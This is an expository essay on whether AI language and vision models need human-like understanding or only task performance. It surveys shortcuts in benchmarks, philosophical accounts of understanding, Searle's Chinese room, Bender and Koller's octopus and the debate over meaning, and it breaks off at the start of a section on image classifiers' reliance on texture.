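# Whether AI systems need to understand language and vision as humans do, or only to perform the tasks

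## What it means to perform a task and what it means to understand it

Language models are computer programs that answer questions, summarise documents and hold conversations in text. Vision-language models do the same with pictures as well as text. Both now do well on tests that people once thought required understanding what words and pictures mean. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the programs have that understanding and whether their users need to care.

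Suppose a hospital asks two systems the same question about the same chest X-ray: does the cloudy area in the lower left lung suggest pneumonia? Both correctly answer yes, but only one has found the cloudy area in the image. The other relied on the wording of the question, because questions that mentioned a cloudy area and named a disease mostly had the answer yes in its training data. If both were asked the same question about a healthy patient's X-ray, only the system that uses the image would have a reason to change its answer. Real models have behaved similarly, answering questions about pictures that nobody supplied.

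Performance is what a system does on a task, measured by its outputs. The two systems perform equally well on the one question about the sick patient. Capability is a lasting ability to perform a kind of task across a stated range of conditions, such as reading chest X-rays from any adult patient however the doctor words the question. (Philosophers often call roughly the same thing "competence.") Understanding is a grasp of how things in a domain depend on one another. This grasp explains success on new cases. Accounts differ on what else understanding requires.

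### How developers build the models and test them

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers and joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. To train it, developers split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over a corpus that can run to trillions of words. The resulting network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it again on sample requests with good replies, and then on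 people's rankings of its answers.

For a vision-language model, software also turns the picture into tokens, typically one for each small patch. Developers train the network on pictures paired with text, so that it predicts the text from the picture and the preceding words. When the words alone are enough to predict the answer, this training doesn't force the network to use the picture.

Training a system to predict tokens does not prove that it only predicts tokens and so cannot understand anything. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the later rounds of training, which have goals other than predicting the next token, and it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point about evolution, where selection for survival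 and reproduction produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. This argument does not show that any model understands, and people have to examine the trained models to find that out.

Most examinations use a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with scored answers. A model can score well on one by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but is not what the task is about. The wording of the X-ray question was a shortcut. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) mentions two that image classifiers use, surface texture and the background behind an object. A model may also do well because its training text included the benchmark's questions or close copies of them. Low scores can mislead too. Millière and Buckner point out that a system may fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability under test.

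To detect shortcuts, researchers test models on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the models were trained on. Freeborn describes a small experiment by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, who trained a three-layer network to return whatever number it received. The training data contained only a small set of even numbers. The network worked on even numbers close to those in the set but gave nonsense for odd ones.

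"Unlike" is harder to define than this example suggests. One group of researchers counted an input as unlike the training data if it fell outside the smallest convex region containing all the training points. In spaces of more than about a hundred dimensions, where nearly all practical models work, almost every new input falls outside that region, so by this measure models almost always go beyond their training data. The AI researcher François Chollet instead measures nearness along the much thinner surface on which natural images and sentences tend to lie, and by that measure most successes involve inputs close to the training data. Freeborn thinks both are probably right. A report that a model succeeded out of distribution is therefore of little use unless it states how the new cases differed from the training data.

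Researchers can also look inside a model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out a procedure, such as making a verb agree with its subject. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will favour "is", and one that matches it to the subject will favour "are". Finding a feature does not prove that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that provides stronger evidence. Researchers erased the singular-or-plural information from a model's internal activity, and its verb agreement got worse.

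### Accounts of understanding

Test results alone cannot determine whether good performance is understanding or only a sign of it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%, because its formula leaves out air friction. A scientist who thinks benchmark performance constitutes understanding will rank LOOK-UP higher. A colleague who treats performance as indirect evidence about what is inside the program may rank EQUATION higher, even if the two scientists agree on all the facts.

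Most philosophical accounts start from the everyday idea that to understand something is to see how its parts connect. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare a novice driver with a mechanic. The driver knows to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. The mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid keeps the engine from overheating and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow. EQUATION contains a connection of this kind, between time and distance, whereas LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers.

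The philosopher James Woodward replaces the metaphor of "seeing" with a causal account, in which understanding a system means being able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. If an object had fallen for twice as long, for example, it would have fallen four times as far. EQUATION gives that answer for any original duration, but LOOK-UP gives it only when the table has entries for both durations.

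Ability accounts treat understanding as a cluster of abilities, such as predicting, solving problems, recognising instances and judging between rival explanations, regardless of what is inside the person or system. Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use fits this view, since it implies that someone who can use "bottle" properly in different settings understands the word. An ability account can still favour EQUATION if the test includes times missing from the table. However, it is difficult to decide how wide an ability a finite run of successes shows. For example, good predictions in a vacuum do not establish that a system understands how a feather moves in a wind.

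For others, to understand many cases is to compress them under one rule. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote that "comprehension is compression", and there is a standard way to make the idea exact. Let D be the data, M a model of the data, and L the length of a description in bits. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D),

that is, if writing down the rule, plus everything that the rule leaves open or gets wrong, takes fewer bits than writing out the data. LOOK-UP's table grows with each new measurement. EQUATION's formula stays the same length, and only its corrections for friction add to the bill.

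Queloz and Beckmann accept that understanding brings compression but deny that the two are the same. They imagine a stenographer who copies Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions into shorthand. The book becomes much shorter, but nobody understands the heavens any better. Johannes Kepler's three laws shortened the same records by capturing how the planets move. Shortcuts also count against equating compression with understanding. Freeborn observes that a classifier that relies on background scenery has compressed its training data, but in the wrong way.

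Grounding accounts focus on the connection between words or symbols and the things they are about. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that outputs only "class 949". On a grounding account, this output is about strawberries because the training images for the class showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. Some philosophers argue that a language model is connected to the world indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text. Critics reply that the connection requires perception and action, or an intention to communicate. LOOK-UP meets the grounding standard rather well. If its entries are real measurements, it is directly connected to real falling objects, though hardly to gravity in general.

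Freeborn's definition of what he calls systematic understanding borrows from several of these accounts and leaves out anything that presupposes a human mind. An agent S, which may be a person or a machine, systematically understands a property p of a target system T insofar as:

- S contains a part, M, that functions as an adequate model of some aspect of T
- M systematically tracks p without memorising it
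- appropriate bridge principles connect the terms of M to those of T
- S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

In EQUATION, the model is the formula, the property is the distance fallen, and the bridge principles are the conventions that t stands for seconds on a clock and d for metres of fall. LOOK-UP fails the condition on memorisation. The list does not mention belief, feeling or speech, so a child who can sort unfamiliar pets into cats and dogs satisfies it to some degree, as does an athlete who catches balls but has never studied physics. Freeborn calls this notion of understanding deliberately thin and does not offer it as the ordinary meaning of the word.

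Freeborn argues that neural networks often do understand on this definition, but in fragments that are locally reliable and connected by few general principles. Freeborn withholds judgment on language models because we would first need to know whether a model systematically understands human language, and then whether that would give it any understanding of the world that language describes.

### Turing's replacement and Dennett's phrase

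In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing sought to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that didn't depend on defining its terms. He objected that if common usage settled what the words mean, an opinion poll would settle the answer, which he thought absurd. He proposed a game in which a man and a woman, out of sight, send typed replies to an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) contrasts this remark with Ada Lovelace's warning in 1842 against exaggerated ideas of what a calculating engine could do.

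Turing's imitation game tests only whether a machine's outputs resemble a person's. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, it would not hurt a machine's chances in the game. Resembling a person is a different standard from being correct, and someone who wants an X-ray read cares mainly about correctness.

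Turing also considered the opposite case, a machine that does something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that there would be no need to worry about it if a machine did play the game well. He therefore treated success in the game as evidence of thinking, while failure left the question open. Turing was writing about thinking, but Chen and colleagues note that the same reasoning applied to understanding gives an ability account. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* (2026) describes John Searle's Chinese room argument as a direct criticism of this criterion.

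Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, took a different lesson from Turing. "Computer" was once a job title for people who calculated by fixed rules, and they needed to understand some mathematics. Turing saw that a machine could do the same work without understanding any. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) compared this to Darwin's discovery that natural selection builds intricate organisms without any knowledge of how to build them. Dennett wrote that to be a perfect computing machine, "it is not requisite to know what arithmetic is".

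Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for what Darwin and Turing had both found. In remarks published by Big Think, he complained that people send their children to university for comprehension, as if competence came from it, and look down on drill. He held that this is backwards, and that comprehension is an effect of many competences. On that view, a system with enough of the right competences might have some comprehension, so the phrase hardly rules out understanding in machines.

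### Human-like understanding and consciousness

Human-like understanding uses the concepts, evidence and procedures that people use, and fails where people fail. A system could lack it and still grasp a domain in a way that explains its success on new cases. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI systems can solve research-level mathematics problems but have also stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A mathematician would be very unlikely to do both. One may take this as proof that the systems understand nothing, or as a sign that they understand differently from people. Nguyen leaves open whether understanding must be human-like.

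Queloz and Beckmann give a reason to expect an AI system's understanding to take a different form from human understanding. People have to fit what they understand into a small memory, show it to those who might rely on them, and teach it to students. These requirements favour a few principles that someone can state aloud. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to meet them. It may end up with what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, in which good predictions come from a model too complicated for anyone to follow. If they are right, the fact that nobody can follow a network's workings is weak evidence that it lacks understanding, though it leaves users with less to check.

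Whether understanding requires consciousness is a separate question. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers used to dismiss the idea, but that some now think conscious imagining adds something. Someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may still grasp the fact better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. But the feeling of having understood something is a poor guide to whether one has. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, the philosopher of science Henk de Regt has an account of understanding that does not depend on subjective awareness, and he and his colleagues have begun work on a common benchmark for people and machines. Conscious experience may well matter for understanding another person's grief, but it is harder to see what it would add to reading an X-ray.

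### Three views, and three senses of "need"

On the performance-only view, only reliable outputs matter, and people can drop the question of understanding. The philosopher Philipp Koralus, quoted by Queloz and Beckmann, comes close to this when he writes that what is worth caring about in understanding is "competence". Robert Brandom, whom they also discuss, keeps the question and answers that understanding just is practical mastery. On the sceptical view, current models do not understand, however well they perform. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun holds that current AI systems do not understand the world and are not even as smart as a household cat.

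The attributing view is that at least some current models understand at least some of what they process. Geoffrey Hinton, another of the pioneers, believes that large language models understand language. He also believes that they can have experiences in the way humans do, which the attributing view does not require. Nguyen, who reports both Hinton's and LeCun's positions, adds that Hinton does not appear to define understanding anywhere. The two men may disagree partly because Hinton is talking about understanding language and LeCun about understanding the world.

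Whether AI systems need to understand depends on what the understanding is for. A system might need it to do a task, if nothing else would produce the right outputs. Some tasks require no understanding. A pocket calculator does arithmetic without it, and the system that got the pneumonia question right from its wording didn't need it either, if the task was only to answer that question.

A system might instead need understanding before anyone should trust it with the task. Queloz and Beckmann think that people have the concept of understanding largely to help them decide whom to trust in this way. Nobody can watch a doctor treat every possible patient, so people ask for an explanation or pose a hypothetical case, and take a good answer as a sign that the doctor will remain competent in unfamiliar conditions. Queloz and Beckmann grant that competence can be robust for other reasons. A warrior's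 competence, for example, may depend on strength and reflexes.

Finally, a system might need understanding to do some kinds of harm, such as deliberate deception. Keller and Eisenmann argue that to plant a false belief in someone on purpose, an agent must understand that others can hold false beliefs. Other kinds of harm require no understanding. For example, the system that ignored the image could send a healthy patient for treatment without knowing what a lung is.

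## The Chinese room and the octopus

The American philosopher John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that a system could pass Turing's test in Chinese without understanding Chinese. He was attacking what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He did not object to weak AI, the view that computers only simulate thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* notes that a simulation can still help people study the mind, just as a simulated storm helps them study the weather.

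### The person in the room

Searle took his example from Yale, where Roger Schank and his colleagues had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear the story infer that he didn't eat the hamburger. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained an outline of what usually happens in restaurants.

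Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with a rule book in English and three batches of Chinese writing, which look to him like meaningless squiggles. The first batch is the outline about restaurants, the second is a story and the third is a list of questions, but he doesn't know this. He follows the rules to match characters by shape alone, copies out other characters and passes them out of the room. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's.

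The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, and he answers those as any English speaker would. To them, both sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English story, whereas he doesn't even know that the Chinese writing contains a story. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone or anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
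2. The person in the room runs that program.
3. The person in the room understands no Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Searle added that the argument applies to any program, not only Schank's, because a person could work through any other program in the same way. He therefore concluded that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking".

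Searle thought that some machines could think, because he counted brains as machines. He assumed as an empirical fact that the brain's causal powers produce intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something. On his view, an artificial system would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and a program by itself could not supply them. He did not say what those powers were, so his argument gives no way to check whether a particular machine has them.

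Searle later restated the argument more generally. Programs consist of syntax, the shapes and order of symbols, while minds have semantics, or meaning. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics, so programs by themselves are not enough for minds. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics is empirical and could be false. The Chinese room makes it seem obvious only if we assume that what holds for the person in the room holds for everything that could run a program.

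### The systems reply and the robot reply

People who give the systems reply reject the second premise. They say the person is only one part of the system that runs the program, along with the rule book, the batches of writing and his notes. The whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a brain can understand English although no single neuron does.

Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and even leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called the person Mr. Hyde and the process in his head Dr. Jekyll. He agreed that Hyde understands no Chinese but argued that Jekyll does, provided that it meets certain other conditions for understanding. Searle's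 answer therefore works only if any understanding that goes on in a person's head must belong to that person. This is natural to assume about ordinary people, but they haven't memorised a program for conversing in a language they don't understand.

Searle also ridiculed the idea that a person together with "bits of paper" could understand what the person alone does not. Critics replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that this remark showed he had misunderstood the systems reply. The phrase also makes the rule book sound small. If the person had to work through a modern language model with a hundred billion weights, at one multiplication per weight and one per second, he would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token. We can be sure that he would learn no Chinese, but we have hardly any reliable intuitions about the system as a whole. The systems reply blocks Searle's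 argument, but it does not show that the system understands anything.

People who give the robot reply don't dispute any of the three premises. They accept that a program shut in a box would understand nothing, but deny that this is true of every machine that runs a program. They say that if the computer were in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would be connected to the hamburgers it sees and picks up. To apply the argument to real machines, Searle's followers must also assume that a machine has nothing relevant to understanding except its program, and people who give the robot reply reject that assumption.

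Searle first answered that defenders of the robot reply concede his main point, since they add causal contact with the world to the program. He then imagined the room inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters now come from the robot's camera, and some of those that the person in the room passes out make its limbs move, but the person doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match. The first answer is fair, but the second again treats the person as the whole machine, so a defender of the robot can respond with the systems reply.

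Searle granted that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to say that it understood. But he thought we should withdraw that judgment once we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. No test of performance could therefore prove him wrong, and his argument gives no reason to expect a machine without understanding to perform badly.

In a more recent criticism, *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim argues that people find the room persuasive because they imagine a fixed book of rules in which "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relation to each other. AI programs in 1980 worked roughly like that. Today's models get their rules from training rather than from an author, and related words acquire related internal patterns. Kim claims only that Searle's conclusion needs new support when people apply it to such systems, not that it is false. Searle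 could answer that a person can also do a neural network's arithmetic by hand. That answer saves the third premise but does not address the systems reply.

### From a dictionary to an octopus

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, turned Searle's argument into a question about how symbols get their meanings, which he called the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*, he compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a person who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, which lead to more definitions. To learn what the words mean, the person has to connect some of them to something outside the language, such as things he can see or handle.

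The learner does not have to do this for every word. In Harnad's example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes learns from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and can then recognise a zebra at first sight. A small number of grounded words may therefore be enough for learning many others from text. Symbol grounding is a more practical problem than Searle's, because engineers can try to solve it by giving a system senses and letting it act.

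Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the idea to language models. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Both are computational linguists, and they wrote the paper partly because other researchers were describing models as "understanding" language on the strength of good test results. They distinguished form, which is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, from meaning. They defined meaning as a relation

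M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things that speakers use expressions to get across. Most intents concern something outside language. A language model's training text contains members of E but no members of I. Bender and Koller concluded that a system that learns only from form has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

In the octopus thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus finds the cable and listens in. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns, and after a while it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself.

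At first A notices nothing. When she describes a sunset or complains about her day, the octopus sends the sort of reply B used to send. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks what he thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but B has often answered similar messages with praise, so it can reply that this is a great idea. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning of the reply herself.

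Then a bear attacks A. She has only some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no idea what bears and sticks are, and repeating B's old phrases won't help. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail Turing's test at this point, provided A survived long enough to notice the deception. When they gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced irrelevant dialogue instead of advice.

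A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of the paper deals with other problems with building ever larger models, including energy use and prejudice in the training text. Its best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", continues the octopus argument. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the phrase describes language models as gluing pieces of language together by probability, without any reference to meaning. Bender and her co-authors also warn that readers will find meaning in the output, as A does in the octopus's praise.

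People who call language models "parrots" make two accusations. The first is that the models merely repeat their training text. Søgaard replies that most models can memorise only a small fraction of that text. A model might remember that the line "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou" ends with "viewest", but for most sentences it has to guess, and guessing well requires some knowledge of how words relate. The second is that the models recombine words with no connection to anything outside the text, and showing that they produce new sentences does not answer this accusation.

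### How the octopus prediction has fared

Searle allowed the room to answer perfectly, but Bender and Koller expected the octopus's answers to reveal that it did not understand. That prediction can be tested, and a model that dealt with every emergency would refute it. Their claim that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone is not testable in the same way, because they derived it from a definition of meaning, so the model's success would not refute it.

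The bear scenario has turned out to be a poor test. Present-day chatbots usually give sensible advice to someone who must fend off an angry bear with a few sticks, but they were trained on a great deal of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had only the small talk of two islanders. Their training text may also include Bender and Koller's story and the many discussions of it. A fair test would need a situation that the training text does not cover.

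Patel and Pavlick came closer to this in 2022 with GPT-3, which had learned from text alone. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Patel and Pavlick described a simple grid in text and gave the model a few examples of how words such as "left" or "north" applied to it. The model then correctly used direction words that were not among the examples. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the grid, which changed where every direction word pointed but kept the relations among the directions the same. It failed when they scrambled the words so that those relations no longer held. We would expect this if GPT-3 had learned from text how directions relate to one another and needed only a few examples to apply them to a new space. Harnad's zebra example works in much the same way. However, the grid was also text, so the experiment did not show that GPT-3 could find north on a real island.

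Other results support the sceptics. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was unlikely. The rule was the same in both cases, so a system that had fully grasped it should have shown a much smaller gap. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, but according to van Duijn and colleagues their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is as a piece of text. Performance also fell sharply in experiments with unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9.

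In a failure known as the reversal curse, a model that can name a celebrity's parent often cannot name the celebrity when given the parent's name. Yet models easily reverse the relation when the facts are in the conversation, so the fault seems to lie in how training stores facts, not in the model's grasp of what a parent is.

On this record, Bender and Koller underestimated how far a system could get with text alone, but they were right that its successes would depend on the text in ways that a person's would not. Systems have mostly failed when given unlikely wording or unfamiliar rules, while they now routinely handle emergencies like the one in the octopus story.

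Most leading systems no longer learn from text alone. Many take images and sound as input, and some act as agents, carrying out actions and receiving the results. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback on its use of the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think this is the kind of connection the sceptics asked for, and that it weakens the premise of the octopus argument. They add that the feedback reaches the model mostly as more text, and changes the model's weights only if developers use it in later training. They know of no study that tests whether acting this way changes how a model represents the words.

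Images have not removed the difficulty either. Kamath and colleagues found in 2023 that vision-language models struggled with relations as basic as "left of" and "under", and a large study by Wang and colleagues in 2026 found that many known problems with such models persist. A camera gives a system the means to connect "under" with things that are under other things, but doesn't guarantee that the system will learn the connection in training.

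In 2020, models did well on several tasks that seemed to require meaning. Bender and Koller replied that such a model had probably learned an incomplete reflection of meaning, much as grammar partly reflects meaning. They also allowed that a system might learn meaning if its training data included suitable information besides form, so success by a model with image input does not contradict them. These replies are consistent with the original paper, but they mean we can no longer infer much from its central claim about how well current systems will perform.

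In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, conducted before chatbots became popular, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The argument from intentions

Some sceptics no longer base their case on the models' failures. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) grant that chatbots produce fluent and informative text, but argue that an output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

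Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say her statement was false. If it was, her intention settled what she said, even though every listener had good reason to interpret her differently. They extend the point to all language, because any string of sounds or marks could have meant something else under different conventions, and speakers have to latch on to one set of conventions.

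These intentions need not be conscious. Sita only needs a concept of the mammal that leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that anything similar happens in a language model. The model receives "bat" as a numerical code that is the same for the animal and the cricket bat, and it is trained only to predict tokens. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no way for the network to represent that its numbers stand for words.

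The point about the numerical code is weaker than it looks, because only the starting code is the same for both meanings. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that current models then represent a word differently in different contexts, such as "play" in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a model can represent the two kinds of bat differently without its representations being about either. But that is the grounding problem again, and the ambiguity of "bat" adds nothing to it.

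Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the apparent meaning of chatbot answers with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose an ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a trail in the shape of Sita's sentence about a bat. A passer-by will read it as a sentence and may picture an animal or a cricket bat, but the ant has said nothing. They call the meaning the passer-by attributes to the trail "ersatz meaning". They think people attribute meaning to chatbot answers in the same way and often gain knowledge by doing so. If a chatbot states that a bat is a mammal that can fly, the useful reading is obvious. On this account, an answer can be reliable and useful without meaning anything, so a system doesn't need meaningful outputs to perform well.

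### Meaning from a community or from other words

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen reject the demand for such intentions. In their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano, and the claim is false, since Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something false about Peano, because she got his name from a community that uses it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models get their words from the same community and may refer to things in the same way.

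Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that Lucy refers to Peano but say that to do so she must intend, at least implicitly, to use the name as others do. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it. The dispute then depends on what counts as an intention, and better model performance will not settle it.

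In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People understand "justice", "prime number" and "quark" without perceiving any of them, and "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists. Text contains much information about how such concepts relate, so a model might learn their meanings from text alone. If they are right, Harnad's learner could learn more from the Chinese–Chinese dictionary than it seems, provided the dictionary is rich enough.

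Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the word "and", which should be the easiest case for such a theory because it doesn't refer to any object. Its role is to make "A and B" true only when both parts are true. An electrical switch called an AND gate follows the same pattern with high and low voltages, but nobody thinks the switch means anything by it. So one isolated pattern isn't enough for meaning. The example is weaker evidence about a system that connects "and" with thousands of other words, because far fewer things in the world have a structure of that size and shape.

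They also imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English but have very different meanings. If its text had all the same statistics as English, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that the weights can't be sensitive to meaning. Such a community is hard to describe in detail. If "bear" meant coconut, people would seldom write that a bear had chased them up a hill, and the statistics would change. What people write depends partly on what happens to them, which is why text can contain information about the world.

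### Søgaard's map

Søgaard sorts the published views into five positions, which differ on which kinds of semantics, inferential or referential, a model has and on where reference would come from. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, such as the fact that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns the relation between words and the things they are about.

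| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | Source of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | None |
| Inference only | Yes | No | None |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes | A likeness between the model's internal organisation and the world's |
| Reference through community | Yes | Yes | The history of the words in the training text |
| Reference for chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Exchanges with people |

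Søgaard places Searle and Bender and Koller in the first row, Piantadosi and Hill in the second, and Mandelkern and Linzen in the fourth. He suspects the first two groups hardly disagree with each other. Models do very well at telling which sentences follow from which, and to deny that they have inferential semantics, one would have to suppose that they have memorised every inference. He thinks those who say "syntax only" mean that the models lack reference.

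Søgaard's case for reference through structure begins with translation. Researchers have compiled bilingual dictionaries using software that was given no translated examples. The software compares how the words within each language relate to one another and matches the two patterns. Søgaard argues that this could not work if the models had learned only syntax or inferential relations. Harnad's example of a person learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary suggests a good objection, since someone who matched that dictionary with a Korean–Korean one would still not have connected either word for "horse" to an actual horse. Researchers can also match language models with models trained on images and with recordings of brain activity, which is stronger evidence. Søgaard claims only that this supports weak reference, meaning reference to some representation of the world rather than to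 the world itself.

Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a language model so good at conversation that further training with human feedback leaves every weight unchanged. On this view, the chatbot would have referential semantics and the original model would not, although the two were identical. If copies of both spread across the internet, people could tell which ones understood only by tracing their histories. Søgaard calls this absurd, but people who think that meaning depends on history already accept similar results. They hold, for example, that an ant's trail means nothing even if it has exactly the same shape as a sentence written by a person. Schüle objects, less contentiously, that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities before developers added this kind of training.

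Søgaard also finds the appeal to community too permissive on its own. A failed model that has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops has the same causal connection to human writers as a good one. He therefore proposes a sixth position, in which both internal structure and external history contribute to reference. Structure naturally fixes the meaning of colour words, while history is better suited to proper names. Names seem to need history because nothing in the pattern of Lucy's beliefs picks out Peano rather than Gödel.

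### Rejecting the standards

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, argues that critics judge models by standards from disputed theories of language. Noam Chomsky's followers ask for an innate grammar, and Bender and Koller ask for grounding. Borchmann prefers the approach of Witold Mańczak, a Polish linguist who defined language as everything people say and write, and held that frequency of use is the main force shaping it. Mańczak also thought that linguists should test an analysis by using it to produce language, as chemists confirmed the composition of water by making it from hydrogen and oxygen. By that test, language models have succeeded where decades of formal grammar had not.

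On this view, to use "justice" correctly, a model needs only to learn how the word connects to others such as "law", "fairness" and "crime". Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether this is human-like understanding, since nobody refuses to use a calculator because it doesn't know what 1 + 2 really means. His position is close to the performance-only view, though he limits it to performance with language and admits he has no complete theory of meaning.

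Borchmann is right that "grounding" presupposes a theory, but so does Mańczak's definition. If language is only the totality of texts, then a model of texts is a model of language, and the critics are wrong by definition. Mańczak himself held that the meanings of some words have to be taken as given, much like the axioms of mathematics, and Harnad asked where a learner gets those first meanings. Borchmann also writes that language models are imperfect tools because they *only* model language. That matters to anyone who asks about something other than language. The woman on the island wants to know what will stop a bear, and what people usually write about bears helps her only so far as it is accurate and fits her situation.

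## Image recognition that does not work like human sight

A system that takes in pictures has a more direct connection to bears than one that has only read about them. But it may recognise a bear by cues that people ignore or cannot see. Researchers found in 2018 and 2019 that image classifiers used both kinds of cue, and that these cues worked well on ordinary photographs.

### Texture against shape

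An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. In the 2010s, the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which scan a picture with many small filters and combine the results over several layers. Researchers usually trained and tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A common view was that the first layers detected edges, later layers assembled the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognised the shapes of whole objects. People rely mainly on shape, which may be why they easily recognise line drawings and ancient cave paintings.

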